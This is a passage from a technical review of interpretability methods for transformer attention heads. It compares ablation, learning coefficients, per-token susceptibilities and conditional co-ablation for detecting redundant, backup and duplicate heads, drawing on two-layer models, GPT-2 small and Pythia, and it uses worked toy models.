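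Four runs would not be enough to answer the question. The runs with one induction head also had only one previous-token head, so a difference in ablation scores could come from either layer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to examine several seeds of a two-layer model and found that the induction-related curves of the layer 1 heads had very regular shapes. But it examined only the first seed closely and did not explain the differences between seeds.

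### Head 0.5 and the layer above it

Self-repair is possible for head 0.5 because all eight heads in layer 1 can read its output. Late in the stage when induction heads form, the weights of the layer 1 multigram heads became much better aligned with what 0.5 writes, and soon afterwards this alignment fell just as sharply. If some of these heads contribute more when 0.5 is ablated, its ablation score will be too low.

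Head 0.5 attends almost entirely to its own position, so its output depends mostly on the current token, whose embedding is already in the residual stream. A simpler possibility is that layer 1 heads get much of the same information from that embedding without changing how they work.

Comparing the direct and total effects of ablating head 0.5 would help distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues used a related method elsewhere in the paper when they ablated the layer 0 multigram heads only as inputs to the bracket-closing head 1.5, and the model became worse at closing nested brackets. They did not report such an experiment for head 0.5. They also wrote that they do not fully understand what this head does, so there is no independent account of its role to check either measure against.

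### Induction heads in larger models

The conference version adds a test on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. The difference between a head's coefficient on code and on The Pile separated the model's one previous-token head, 2.1, from the rest of its layer. It also singled out a group of heads in layer 3, and attention patterns confirmed that all of these except 3.2 were induction heads. Wang and colleagues did not compare these results with ablation scores, so it is unknown whether the disagreement over 1.6 also occurs in a model where later layers could repair the loss of an induction head.

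Newer ablation studies suggest that larger models spread induction over many heads. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), ablating one induction head had little effect on a model's ability to detect patterns, while ablating more than three effectively disabled it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found 11 heads in Pythia-410M that were strongly selective for induction, and removing all of them lowered the model's induction score from 3.7% to zero. But induction is not spread evenly across heads. Removing head 11.14 alone halved the score, even though this head mainly attends to the first token of the text.

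*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a much larger group in Pythia-2.8B. Ablating 443 of its 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the benefit from seeing a sequence a second time, while ablating the same number of other heads removed only 2.9%. Many of the 443 probably support induction without being induction heads themselves. In these models, a single head could have a low ablation score because other heads duplicate it, because later layers compensate for its loss, or both. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* has since estimated learning coefficients for 144 separate components at 12 points in training, so comparisons with ablation are no longer limited to two-layer models.

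## Per-token susceptibilities that do not track ablation

The comparison for head 1.6 used averages over large amounts of text. Baker and colleagues compared ablation with a developmental measure token by token in the same two-layer model and found almost no relation between the two.

### How a shift in the data becomes a value for each token

Suppose the training data shifts slightly, so that a small fraction $h$ of the text now comes from another source, such as computer code. Susceptibility measures how one head would respond. The researchers sample settings of the head's weights near the trained ones, as for the learning coefficient. Let $\varphi$ be the amount by which a sampled setting raises the model's loss $L$. When the data shifts, different settings become likely, and the average of $\varphi$ changes. The susceptibility is the rate of this change, which equals a covariance:

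$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle \varphi \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\varphi,\ L' - L\big)$$

Here $L'$ is the loss on the new source, and $n\beta$ is the same sampling setting as before. Estimating the covariance requires only samples drawn on the original data, without retraining the model on the shifted data. Apart from a constant factor, $\chi$ is roughly the rate at which the head's refined learning coefficient changes as the data shifts.

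Since $L'$ is an average over tokens, the susceptibility splits into one value for each token $y$ in its context $x$:

$$\chi_{xy} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\varphi,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. When Baker and colleagues averaged these values over passages from each source, the averages closely matched the susceptibilities they had estimated directly (a correlation of 0.958).

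### Expression and suppression

Suppose three random settings of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the same settings raise the loss on a particular token by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the covariance between the two losses is positive. The susceptibility is then negative, and Baker and colleagues say that the head expresses the token. If the token's loss instead falls by those amounts, the susceptibility is positive, and they say that the head suppresses the token. They read the sign after subtracting each head's average susceptibility over all tokens.

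The copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small show that heads can lower a token's logit, so the idea is plausible, but the heads' weights don't yet support this reading of the sign. In an appendix, the researchers compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with the average effect its output weights would have on that token's logit. The relation was very weak, and its direction differed from head to head. The test was crude because it averaged over everything a head could write, regardless of what it writes in a given context.

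### The comparison with zero ablation

For heads 0.0 and 1.2, the researchers correlated each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after setting the head's output to zero. They used code from GitHub and a collection of mathematics problems. If both measures reflected the same role, the correlation should be negative, because removing a head that expresses a token should raise that token's loss. The correlation was negligible for all four combinations of head and dataset.

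In a passage of legal text coloured by the per-token susceptibilities of head 1.4, one of the multigram heads, the values were visibly positive where the text repeated an earlier sequence. This would mean that the head suppresses induction. Neither the ablation results nor the model's ordinary loss showed such a pattern.

Baker and colleagues listed the low correlation among their sanity checks, but random numbers would also have passed this check, so it does not show that either measure is right.

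Self-repair is one possible reason for the low correlation between per-token susceptibilities and ablation effects. Eight heads come after head 0.0 and could react to its removal. But repair by later heads can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was negligible for both heads tested, and no head comes after the other one, head 1.2. Redundancy could still matter for 1.2 if another head in its layer makes the same prediction and keeps the loss low.

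Suppression can weaken the correlation when opposing effects cancel. Some of the heads that read the output of head 0.0 may raise a token's logit while others lower it. Ablation measures only the net effect, whereas random changes to the weights may disturb one path more than another.

Noise must also play some part, since each per-token value came from four sampling runs of only 100 draws. The researchers named sampling quality as their main limitation. The values still contain a signal. On scientific papers, head 0.0 had positive values for "to" in ordinary sentences and negative values where "to" was part of a LaTeX formatting command. The ablation values may also be distorted, because zero ablation was the most damaging of the standard methods in Li and Janson's tests.

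Finally, ablation moves a head's output in one direction, to zero, while the sampling used to estimate susceptibilities moves the head's weights in many directions.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives some evidence that this difference matters. The study followed all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B through training on a bracket-matching task. It did not measure susceptibilities, but it compared zero ablation with two smaller changes: scaling a component's output slightly up or down, and changing its weights slightly in random directions. Sensitivity to scaling rose and fell with the ablation effect between checkpoints, with a median rank correlation of 0.97. Sensitivity to the random weight changes had a median correlation of 0.51, most of which came from a trend shared by the whole model. A small change can therefore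 agree closely with complete removal if it acts in the same direction.

The same study examined the eight heads in layer 0 of Pythia-1B, which back one another up. Removing all eight together does far more damage than the sum of the single ablations. Over training, the heads' summed sensitivity to weight changes followed the sum of the single ablations (0.71) but not the joint ablation (0.03). The weight-based measure therefore missed the group's importance just as single ablations did, which counts against the hope that such measures will find what ablation misses.

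### A component shared by almost every head

To look for structure across heads, Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and put the susceptibilities in a table for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table.

| Component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Heads |
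|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | nearly the same for every head |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | separates the induction circuit from the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | includes the heads that close brackets |

The first component has positive values for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative values for spaces and the starts of words. The researchers interpreted it as the model's ability to divide text into words.

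The way they calculate the estimate probably contributes to this component as well. The covariance becomes

$$\hat\chi_{xy} = -\big\langle \varphi\,(\ell_{xy} - L)\big\rangle_{\text{head}} + \langle\varphi\rangle_{\text{head}}\,\big\langle \ell_{xy} - L\big\rangle_{\text{all}}$$

Only that head's weights vary in the averages marked "head", while every weight in the model varies in the one marked "all". The "all" average is the same for every head, and it is high for tokens whose predictions worsen most when the whole network is disturbed. It therefore adds the same pattern to every column of the table, and only the pattern's scale differs between columns.

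This could explain the legal passage without any suppression by head 1.4. Continuing a repeated sequence takes several heads working together, so disturbing the whole model should badly damage such predictions and make the susceptibilities positive for all heads. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found that the unstandardised values for induction patterns were positive for every head. If a positive sign meant suppression, even the induction heads would be suppressing induction, so only the differences between heads are informative here.

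The shared component also weakens the comparison with ablation. In layer 1, it accounts for all but 0.86% of the variance. If ablation is unrelated to the shared component, the correlation for a typical head would be only about 0.09 in size ($\sqrt{0.0086}$), even if the remaining variance matched the ablation results perfectly. In layer 0, the limit would be about 0.22. A negligible correlation for head 1.2 is therefore close to what we would expect from the table alone.

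A fairer test would first subtract each token's average susceptibility across heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, because the shared part would otherwise have dominated the attempt to group similar tokens. The subtraction removes only what all heads have in common. If two heads in a larger group are duplicates, their shared pattern largely survives, but it appears in both heads' columns and doesn't indicate whether the model needs both.

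### The induction circuit in the second component

The second component is better evidence that susceptibilities reflect real structure. It separates the two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, from the other heads in layer 1. In layer 0, it separates the previous-token heads, 0.1 and 0.4, and the current-token head, 0.5, from the rest. Among tokens, it contrasts repeated sequences with word endings. Baker and colleagues counted a repeat only if the second token rarely follows the first in general, which excludes common phrases.

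The second component deserves attention despite its small share of the variance. It accounts for 45% of the layer 1 variance that remains after the shared component is removed. It also changed little across ten different samples of tokens, and it picked out the known circuit in all four training runs, although the induction heads had different positions in each. Choosing the right number of layer 1 heads at random (one or two per run) would identify the induction heads in all four runs only about once in 50,000 attempts.

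A separate analysis followed each head's overall susceptibilities through training. The shared component accounted for 85.78% of the variance, and the next two components again distinguished the multigram heads and the induction heads from the others.

The third component partly agrees with ablation. Five heads stand out in it, and earlier ablations had linked three of them (0.7, 1.3 and 1.5) to closing brackets. The two measures can therefore identify the same heads even though their values for single tokens do not match.

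This evidence does not establish whether head 1.6 makes its own contribution. The second component groups it with previous-token heads, which perform a different step, so heads with the same sign can have different functions. The component would also still group 1.6 with 1.7 if 1.6 merely duplicated what 1.7 does.

### Changing the training data

Wang and Murfet tested the second component without ablating anything. If this component connects certain tokens with the induction circuit, training that puts more or less weight on those tokens should strengthen or weaken the circuit.

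The researchers measured susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps, which took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the model. They scored each token by its value on the second component across all 16 heads. Tokens such as rare biological terms, from their second appearance onwards, had the most negative scores. The researchers then trained new models of the same design for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the text. They multiplied the loss on tokens scoring below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, kept the normal weight for tokens scoring above zero, and used intermediate weights for scores in between. They trained four models for each setting.

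Induction heads were detected with the prefix matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The score depends only on attention, so it is independent of both susceptibility and ablation.

| Weight on the most negative tokens | Induction heads | Variance of the second component (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 0.98% |
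| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. The prediction therefore held in both directions, which is much stronger evidence than a low correlation with ablation. The susceptibilities identified tokens that the circuit needs in order to form.

The experiment is less informative about the susceptibilities themselves. If training doesn't reward a model for continuing repeated sequences, the model is unlikely to learn induction, however the researchers choose the tokens. A simple rule that selects repeated rare sequences might have worked as well, but none of the four settings tested one. Removing the induction tokens also changed the susceptibilities to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

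The retraining experiment provides even less information about individual heads, because each token's score combines all 16 heads and the outcome is the amount of induction that developed in a newly trained model, whose heads do not correspond one to one with those of the original. The second component's share of the variance also does not measure the number of induction heads. It was lower in the model trained with fourfold weight than in the baseline model, although fourfold weight often produced more induction heads.

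The theory behind the experiment suggests how one might target a single head, and why duplicates would resist this. Let $\chi$ be the matrix of susceptibilities, now with one row per head and one column per token, and let $d\mu$ be the desired change in the heads' average values of $\varphi$. The smallest change in the data that should produce it is

$$dh = \chi^{+}\, d\mu$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one. If two heads respond identically to every token, their rows are the same, and any small change in the data affects both equally. No reweighting could then strengthen one without the other. For heads 1.6 and 1.7, whose learning coefficients differ on code, it might be possible to strengthen 1.6 alone by giving more weight to code-like repetition. Nobody has reported trying this.

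The models with three induction heads would be useful for studying redundancy, because the change in training produced the extra heads. Wang and Murfet plotted the loss for one model per setting, and the model trained with fourfold weight had a higher loss on ordinary text than the normally trained one. The altered weighting could have raised the loss in other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra heads are useless. Ablating the three heads separately and together would show whether each contributes something the others do not.

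## Finding idle backups by removing heads together

Researchers would know which heads to ablate together in the retrained two-layer models, but this is rarely obvious in larger models. In a method called conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues start with a "primary" set of heads that researchers already know to perform a task. They remove this set, then look for other heads whose removal does more damage than it did when the primary set was intact.

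### How much a head's effect grows

Take an invented model with one primary head and one backup:

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| none | 3.0 |
| primary | 2.4 |
| backup | 3.0 |
| both | 0.6 |

Removing the backup from the intact model doesn't change the logit difference. Once the primary head is gone, removing the backup lowers the logit difference from 2.4 to 0.6, so the backup's effect has grown from 0 to 1.8. A head that does a separate job might have an effect of 1.0 both times, so its growth would be 0, the same as for a head that does nothing. The primary head's score is also misleading, because removing that head lowers the logit difference by 0.6 with the backup in place and by 2.4 without it.

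GPT-2 small behaves similarly on the name task. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight documented backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven single ablations (0.67). Ablating only the name movers together doesn't reveal this redundancy, because it does slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Joint ablation exposes redundancy only if the group includes the heads that take over.

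To find such heads, Gong and colleagues ablate every candidate head on its own. They then ablate the whole primary set, and ablate every candidate again on top of that. They compare the logits of all tokens, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. Let $z_K$ be the logits after ablating the set $K$, let $S$ be the primary set, and let $u$ be a candidate. Its two effects are

$$\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

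and its score is $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$. Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of an effect, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar\delta$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. If the two names are the only plausible tokens in the invented example, the backup's score is about 0.15 (0.95 × 0.05 × 1.8²).

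Because the score compares logits, it finds backups but can miss duplicates in a model's last layer, possibly including induction heads 1.6 and 1.7. The effects of such duplicates on the logits are nearly additive, so removing one would barely change the measured effect of the other. A researcher needs to compare losses to find them.

### Why a perfectly idle backup looks like a useless head

Gong and colleagues used a small example to prove that single-head scores from the intact model can miss a perfectly idle backup. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary head is present and 0 once it is gone. A backup $b$ and a useless head $n$ both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The logits are

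$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the set of logit changes that produces the right answer. The useless head does not appear in the formula.

With the primary head present, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so ablating $b$ has no effect and the derivative of the logits with respect to $a_b$ is zero. Both are also true of $n$, and the two heads have the same activation. Any score that depends only on activation, ablation effect and derivative must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same value. This includes scores that measure a head's sensitivity to tiny changes in its activation. With the primary head removed, the bracket equals $a_b$ and the backup supplies all of $w$. Ablating $b$ now removes the answer, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

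The proof shows that such a model can exist, but the backups in GPT-2 small are not this idle. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the documented backups' output grew on average by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%. The average damage from ablating one of these backups rose similarly evenly, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them gone. This fits the gradual, roughly proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues described, and it means the intact model contains at least a weak signal that scores can use.

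The change in a candidate's effect on the logits, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, is exactly the sum of its interactions with the removed heads. Two heads interact if ablating them together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In the invented example, the interaction is 2.4 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.8, the same as the backup's growth. With three primary heads, a candidate can interact with each of them, with each pair and with all three at once, which makes seven interactions. The researcher gets their sum from a single joint removal, without testing every subset. However, the researcher cannot tell from this total which primary head the candidate backs up, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

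### Recovering the documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task, with the three name movers as the primary set. It had to find the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. The scores are again the chance that a backup ranks above one of the remaining heads, so random guessing would score 0.5. Versions of the paper differ on some baselines and on the completeness test described below, and the figures here all come from the third version.

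| Ranking based on | Intact model only | Name movers removed only | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Best gradient-based estimate | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The gradient-based estimate uses derivatives to approximate the effects of ablation. It does almost as well as real ablation once it also compares the two states, so most of the improvement comes from the comparison.

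Although co-ablation scores 0.941, only four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads in its ranking, and six are in the top 20. How much it improves on single-head scores also depends on the replacement value. The main results use zero ablation, which Wang and colleagues had avoided. With mean ablation, single-head scores rise to 0.753 and co-ablation to 0.974, narrowing the gap from 0.34 to 0.22.

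The amount of recovery depends on which heads are removed. To test whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to bring out the backups, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the logits. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average recovery of only 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Rescaling does not explain the recovery, which rose to 0.983 when the researchers held the LayerNorm factors at their normal values.

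The method also works when only some of the primary heads are known. Removing only one name mover gave a recovery of 0.94. In a related test, the researchers removed all three but counted only each candidate's interactions with single name movers. This gave 0.927, so interactions involving more than one name mover add little here.

Researchers could also have found these backups without removing any heads. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name scored 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because the first ranking uses a relation between heads and the second uses knowledge of what name movers do. But the results suggest that the backups in GPT-2 small are easier to find than they would be in the worst case.

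The list of eight backups is an imperfect test. Wang and colleagues chose the heads by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, which favors methods that also remove them. A ranking by the change in direct effect, which is close to their criterion, scored 0.971. The list also includes heads 9.0 and 9.7, which cannot react to the removal.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the same heads by replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. Some behaved like backups. Once the name movers were removed, the damage from replacing 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 switched from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But removing the name movers changed the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, by at most 0.02. These are total effects,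 so a later head such as 11.10 could be cancelling a real increase for 10.1 and 10.10. Otherwise, part of the method's score of 0.941 comes from giving high ranks to heads that are not backups in the strict sense.

### Tests of the selected heads

A head's effect can grow without the head repairing anything, so Gong and colleagues tested the eight top-ranked heads as a group. They removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their normal outputs so that they could not react to the removal. If the eight heads were responsible for the repair, the logit difference should fall further than when only the name movers are removed.

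They also used a version of the completeness criterion from the original circuit study. They measured how much removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in the whole model and in the circuit alone. Incompleteness is the gap between these two drops. A circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. The table shows the gap after adding eight heads to that circuit.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss when held fixed | Incompleteness after adding them |
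|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Output varying with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| Best gradient-based estimate, intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The heads chosen by co-ablation clearly respond to the removal, and adding them halves the gap. But heads that aren't backups can also pass either test. The gradient-based set contains none of the eight documented backups, yet holding its heads fixed did more damage than holding all eight backups fixed. The set with the smallest incompleteness contains only one documented backup, and its heads hardly repair anything. This form of completeness compares only the size of the model's response with the size of the circuit's, so unrelated heads can close the gap by changing how much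 the circuit loses.

A third test removed the name movers together with the selected heads, then compared the resulting logit difference with the one left after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The gap between the two averaged 0.99 for the co-ablation set and 1.24 for random sets. Co-ablation had the smallest gap of the methods in the table, but 0.99 is still a large error when the intact logit difference is 2.57.

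### Other tasks and eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to test the score. They removed four kinds of primary heads in GPT-2 small, on three prompt forms each. They then held each remaining head at its normal output, one at a time, and used the extra damage to measure how much that head had been repairing. In 11 of the 12 cases, heads with more growth tended to repair more. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, ranging from 0.20 for name movers to 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. This is too weak to predict much about any particular head from its score.

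They tested the eight other models, which have 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on repeated random sequences. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by one of several methods, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing the sequence. The table gives this damage as a multiple of the damage from removing the same four heads and ten random ones, averaged over the six model families. The last column gives the average without Qwen2.5-7B, where co-ablation did more than 22 times as much damage as the random choice.

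| Ten extra heads chosen by | All six families | Without Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Co-ablation | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| Best gradient-based estimate, intact model | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| Single ablation, intact model | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| Next strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |

Co-ablation beat the random choice in every model. It beat single ablation in five of the eight models, though in one of those the margin was negligible, and its higher average depends on Qwen. The gradient-based estimate, which doesn't require removing any heads first, did slightly better than co-ablation. On these results, co-ablation finds heads that matter once the main induction heads are gone, but so do methods that use only the intact model. The test does not distinguish backups from heads that were already important, because removing either kind does damage.

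### The cost of joint removal

Co-ablation starts from a primary set of heads, which ordinary ablation may not identify well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the output of name mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth of 144 heads. They also did the reverse, inserting 9.9's normal output while the model processed the sentence with three unrelated names. This raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Insertion can therefore reveal a primary head that ablation undervalues. But it showed almost no effect for the previous-token and duplicate-token heads, whose output is useful only when later heads are also processing a sentence with a repeated name.

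Without a primary set, researchers would have to search through combinations of heads. Given a primary set, Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one GPU. At the same speed, ablating every pair of heads would take about 26 hours, and every group of three about a year. Even testing every pair can miss backups, because if any one of three heads can do a job alone, removing two of them changes nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues concluded that any method guaranteed to account for all interactions requires a full search, which is infeasible for current models.

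Larger removals also strengthen the objection about unnatural internal states. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. This is because the other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, and replacing their outputs then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and replacing their outputs raises the logit difference by 1.08. When a head's effect changes after a large removal, the change may reflect how the head behaves in a badly damaged model rather than a backup function.

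## What each measurement records when heads can replace one another

Ablation changes a head's output completely, while developmental measures change its weights slightly. The toy models below, each with only one or two parameters, illustrate what each method would record if heads could replace one another. They are not fitted to any real head.

### One head with an adjustable strength

Let $v$ be the strength of a head's output, with $v = 1$ in the trained model and $v = 0$ after ablation. Suppose the loss exceeds its trained value by

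$$\frac{k}{2}(v-1)^2$$

so that ablating the head costs $k/2$. If $v$ were the head's only weight, then with the sampling settings that Wang and colleagues used for heads 1.6 and 1.7 (an inverse temperature $n\beta$ of 30 and a localisation of 200), the estimated learning coefficient would be

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{30k}{30k+200}$$

| Illustrative model | Ablation score | Estimated coefficient |
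|---|---|---|
| No repair, $k = 100$ | 50 | 0.47 |
| Later components restore 70% of any loss | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| Complete repair that starts only below $v = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.47 |
| Idle backup | 0 | 0 |
| Inert head | 0 | 0.47 |

In the second row, later components make up for 70% of any shortfall in the head's output, the share found in the middle of the Chinchilla model. The change that reaches the output is only $0.3(v-1)$. The loss depends on the square of this change, so $k$ falls from 100 to 9. The ablation score drops to 9% of its former value, but the estimate drops only to 61%.

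In the third row, repair starts when the head has lost half its strength. Ablation triggers repair and therefore measures no effect. The sampled values of $v$ stay too close to 1 to trigger repair, with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the estimate is the same as it would be without repair.

The idle backup's strength has no effect on the loss while the primary head is working, so both measures record zero.

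The inert head always produces the same output, but changing its weights could raise the loss. For example, let its output be $c + ws$, where $c$ is a constant, $s$ varies with the input, and the trained value of $w$ is 0. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the head's mean output is already $c$. The sampling tries other values of $w$, which add noise to the residual stream. If that noise raises the loss by $50w^2$, the estimate is 0.47, the same as for the head in the first row.

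The value $k = 100$ makes the numbers easy to compare but is far too large. A model that guessed uniformly among the 5,000 tokens in the two-layer model's vocabulary would have a loss of only 8.5, so removing a head from a working model would not raise the loss by 50. With $k = 0.1$, ablation raises the loss by a more plausible 0.05, and the estimate is 0.007. If later components again restore 70%, the estimate falls to 9% of its previous value, as the ablation score does. When $30k$ is much smaller than 200, the estimate is roughly $0.075k$, which is proportional to the ablation score and so adds no information.

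Under proportional repair, the coefficient's advantage depends on how steeply the loss rises compared with the pull towards the trained weights. The exact coefficient would be 1/2 with or without 70% repair, because the loss is quadratic either way. A real head has thousands of weights, and some affect the loss much more steeply than others, so 70% repair could reduce the head's estimated coefficient by between almost nothing and 91%.

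The advantage under switched repair doesn't depend on a large $k$. With $k = 0.1$, the switch is still seven standard deviations from the trained value. But switched repair is also the kind with the least evidence, since the responses that researchers have traced step by step were gradual.

Susceptibilities are even more exposed to proportional repair. Suppose the data shifts so that $k$ rises by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. With the localisation of 300 that Baker and colleagues used, the susceptibility in this model is

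$$\chi = -\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{k}{30k+300}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, 70% repair cuts it to 27% when $k$ starts at 100, and to less than 1% when $k$ starts at 0.1. Switched repair leaves it unchanged. An idle backup has a susceptibility of zero for every token, since no sampled setting of its weights changes the overall loss. An inert head again looks the same as a head that does useful work without repair.

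Wang and colleagues suggested that the learning coefficient can be seen as a kind of ablation that measures the average damage from typical small changes in the weights instead of the damage from removal. That is a fair description of these models when the loss is shallow. The two measures disagree when a head responds to a small change in a different kind of way than it responds to removal, as with a switch, or when changing the weights has an effect that removal never has, as with the inert head.

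### Two heads measured together

Single scores can't show whether two heads depend on each other. A researcher can instead compare the score for both heads together with the sum of their separate scores. For duplicates, a simple model of the loss is

$$\frac{k}{2}(v_1+v_2-2)^2$$

Ablating either head alone reduces performance by $k/2$, so the two single-ablation effects add up to $k$. Ablating both heads together reduces performance by $2k$, so each single ablation measures only a quarter of the effect of ablating both.

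The coefficient behaves in the opposite way. With one head fixed, the loss constrains the other, so each head has a coefficient of exactly 1/2, and the two sum to 1. If both heads can vary, weakening one and strengthening the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss then constrains only their total, so the joint coefficient is 1/2, and adding the separate coefficients counts that one constraint twice.

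With $m$ duplicate heads, ablating all of them together raises the loss by $m$ times the sum of the increases from ablating each one alone. Their joint coefficient is $1/m$ of the sum of their individual coefficients. The individual coefficients of eight such heads would add up to 4, although the loss constrains only one combination of the heads.

Other relationships between two heads give different results. In the table, the coefficients are exact, without the effect of localisation.

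| Relationship | Single ablations, summed | Joint ablation | Coefficients, summed | Joint coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | $k$ | $k$ | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicates | $k$ | $2k$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Successive steps | $k$ | $k/2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Primary head and switched backup | 0 | $k/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Primary head and gradual, complete backup | 0 | $k/2$ | 0 | 1/2 |

Successive steps are a problem for the coefficient as a test of redundancy. A previous-token head and an induction head do different parts of one job, and the output needs both. If the signal is the product of their strengths, the loss is

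$$\frac{k}{2}(v_1v_2-1)^2$$

A slight weakening of one head can again be offset by strengthening the other, so the joint coefficient is half the sum, as it is for duplicates. But once one step is missing, removing the other does no further damage, so joint ablation does less damage than the sum of the two separate ablations, whereas for duplicates it does more. A joint coefficient below the sum therefore shows that small changes in the heads can offset each other, but it doesn't show that either head could work without the other.

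The last row extends the small example that Gong and colleagues used in their proof about idle backups. Let the primary head have strength $v_1$, and let the backup, with strength $v_2$, supply whatever share the primary does not. The output falls short by $(1-v_1)(1-v_2)$, and the loss is

$$\frac{k}{2}(1-v_1)^2(1-v_2)^2$$

While either head is at full strength, changing the other has no effect. The single-ablation effect and the single coefficient are therefore zero for both heads, even the primary head, which supplies the whole signal in the intact model. Joint ablation reveals the pair's effect, and the joint coefficient can too, in principle.

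In practice, the joint coefficient would probably miss it. With $k = 100$ and a localisation of 200, the sampling keeps both strengths so close to 1 that the product of their shortfalls is tiny, and the estimate is about 0.03 instead of 0.5. Localisation can also hide duplicates. For two duplicates with $k = 100$, the joint estimate is 0.48 and the sum is 0.94, which is close to the exact ratio, but with $k = 0.1$ the joint estimate is 0.0146 and the sum is 0.0148. A joint estimate that matches the sum is therefore weak evidence that two heads do separate jobs, unless the researcher also shows that the estimate hardly changes when the localisation is relaxed.

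The quadratic models also leave out saturation. In the first section's example of two heads that each add 4 to the correct token's logit, removing both does almost 20 times as much damage as the two single removals added together. The loss is nearly flat when both heads are near full strength, so the same sampling settings would give each head a coefficient of only about 0.0004 for changes in its strength. A head contributes little when the rest of the model has already made the prediction almost certain. Its coefficient could still be high, but only if other changes to its weights increase the loss.

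Whether heads are duplicates or backups, ablating them together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. Their direct effects in the intact model can distinguish the two cases, since only duplicates have substantial ones there. Gong and colleagues found that the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small together added 0.57 to the logit difference when the name movers were working and 1.68 when they were not. As a group, they therefore contributed about a third as much in the intact model as they did without the name movers, which places them between pure duplicates and pure backups.

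### The documented cases

Most of the cases fit one of these models only loosely, and nearly all of them lack a comparison that would settle the matter.

| Case | Closest model | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers in GPT-2 small | proportional repair, partly through heads that suppress less | learning coefficients, with later heads free and with them frozen |
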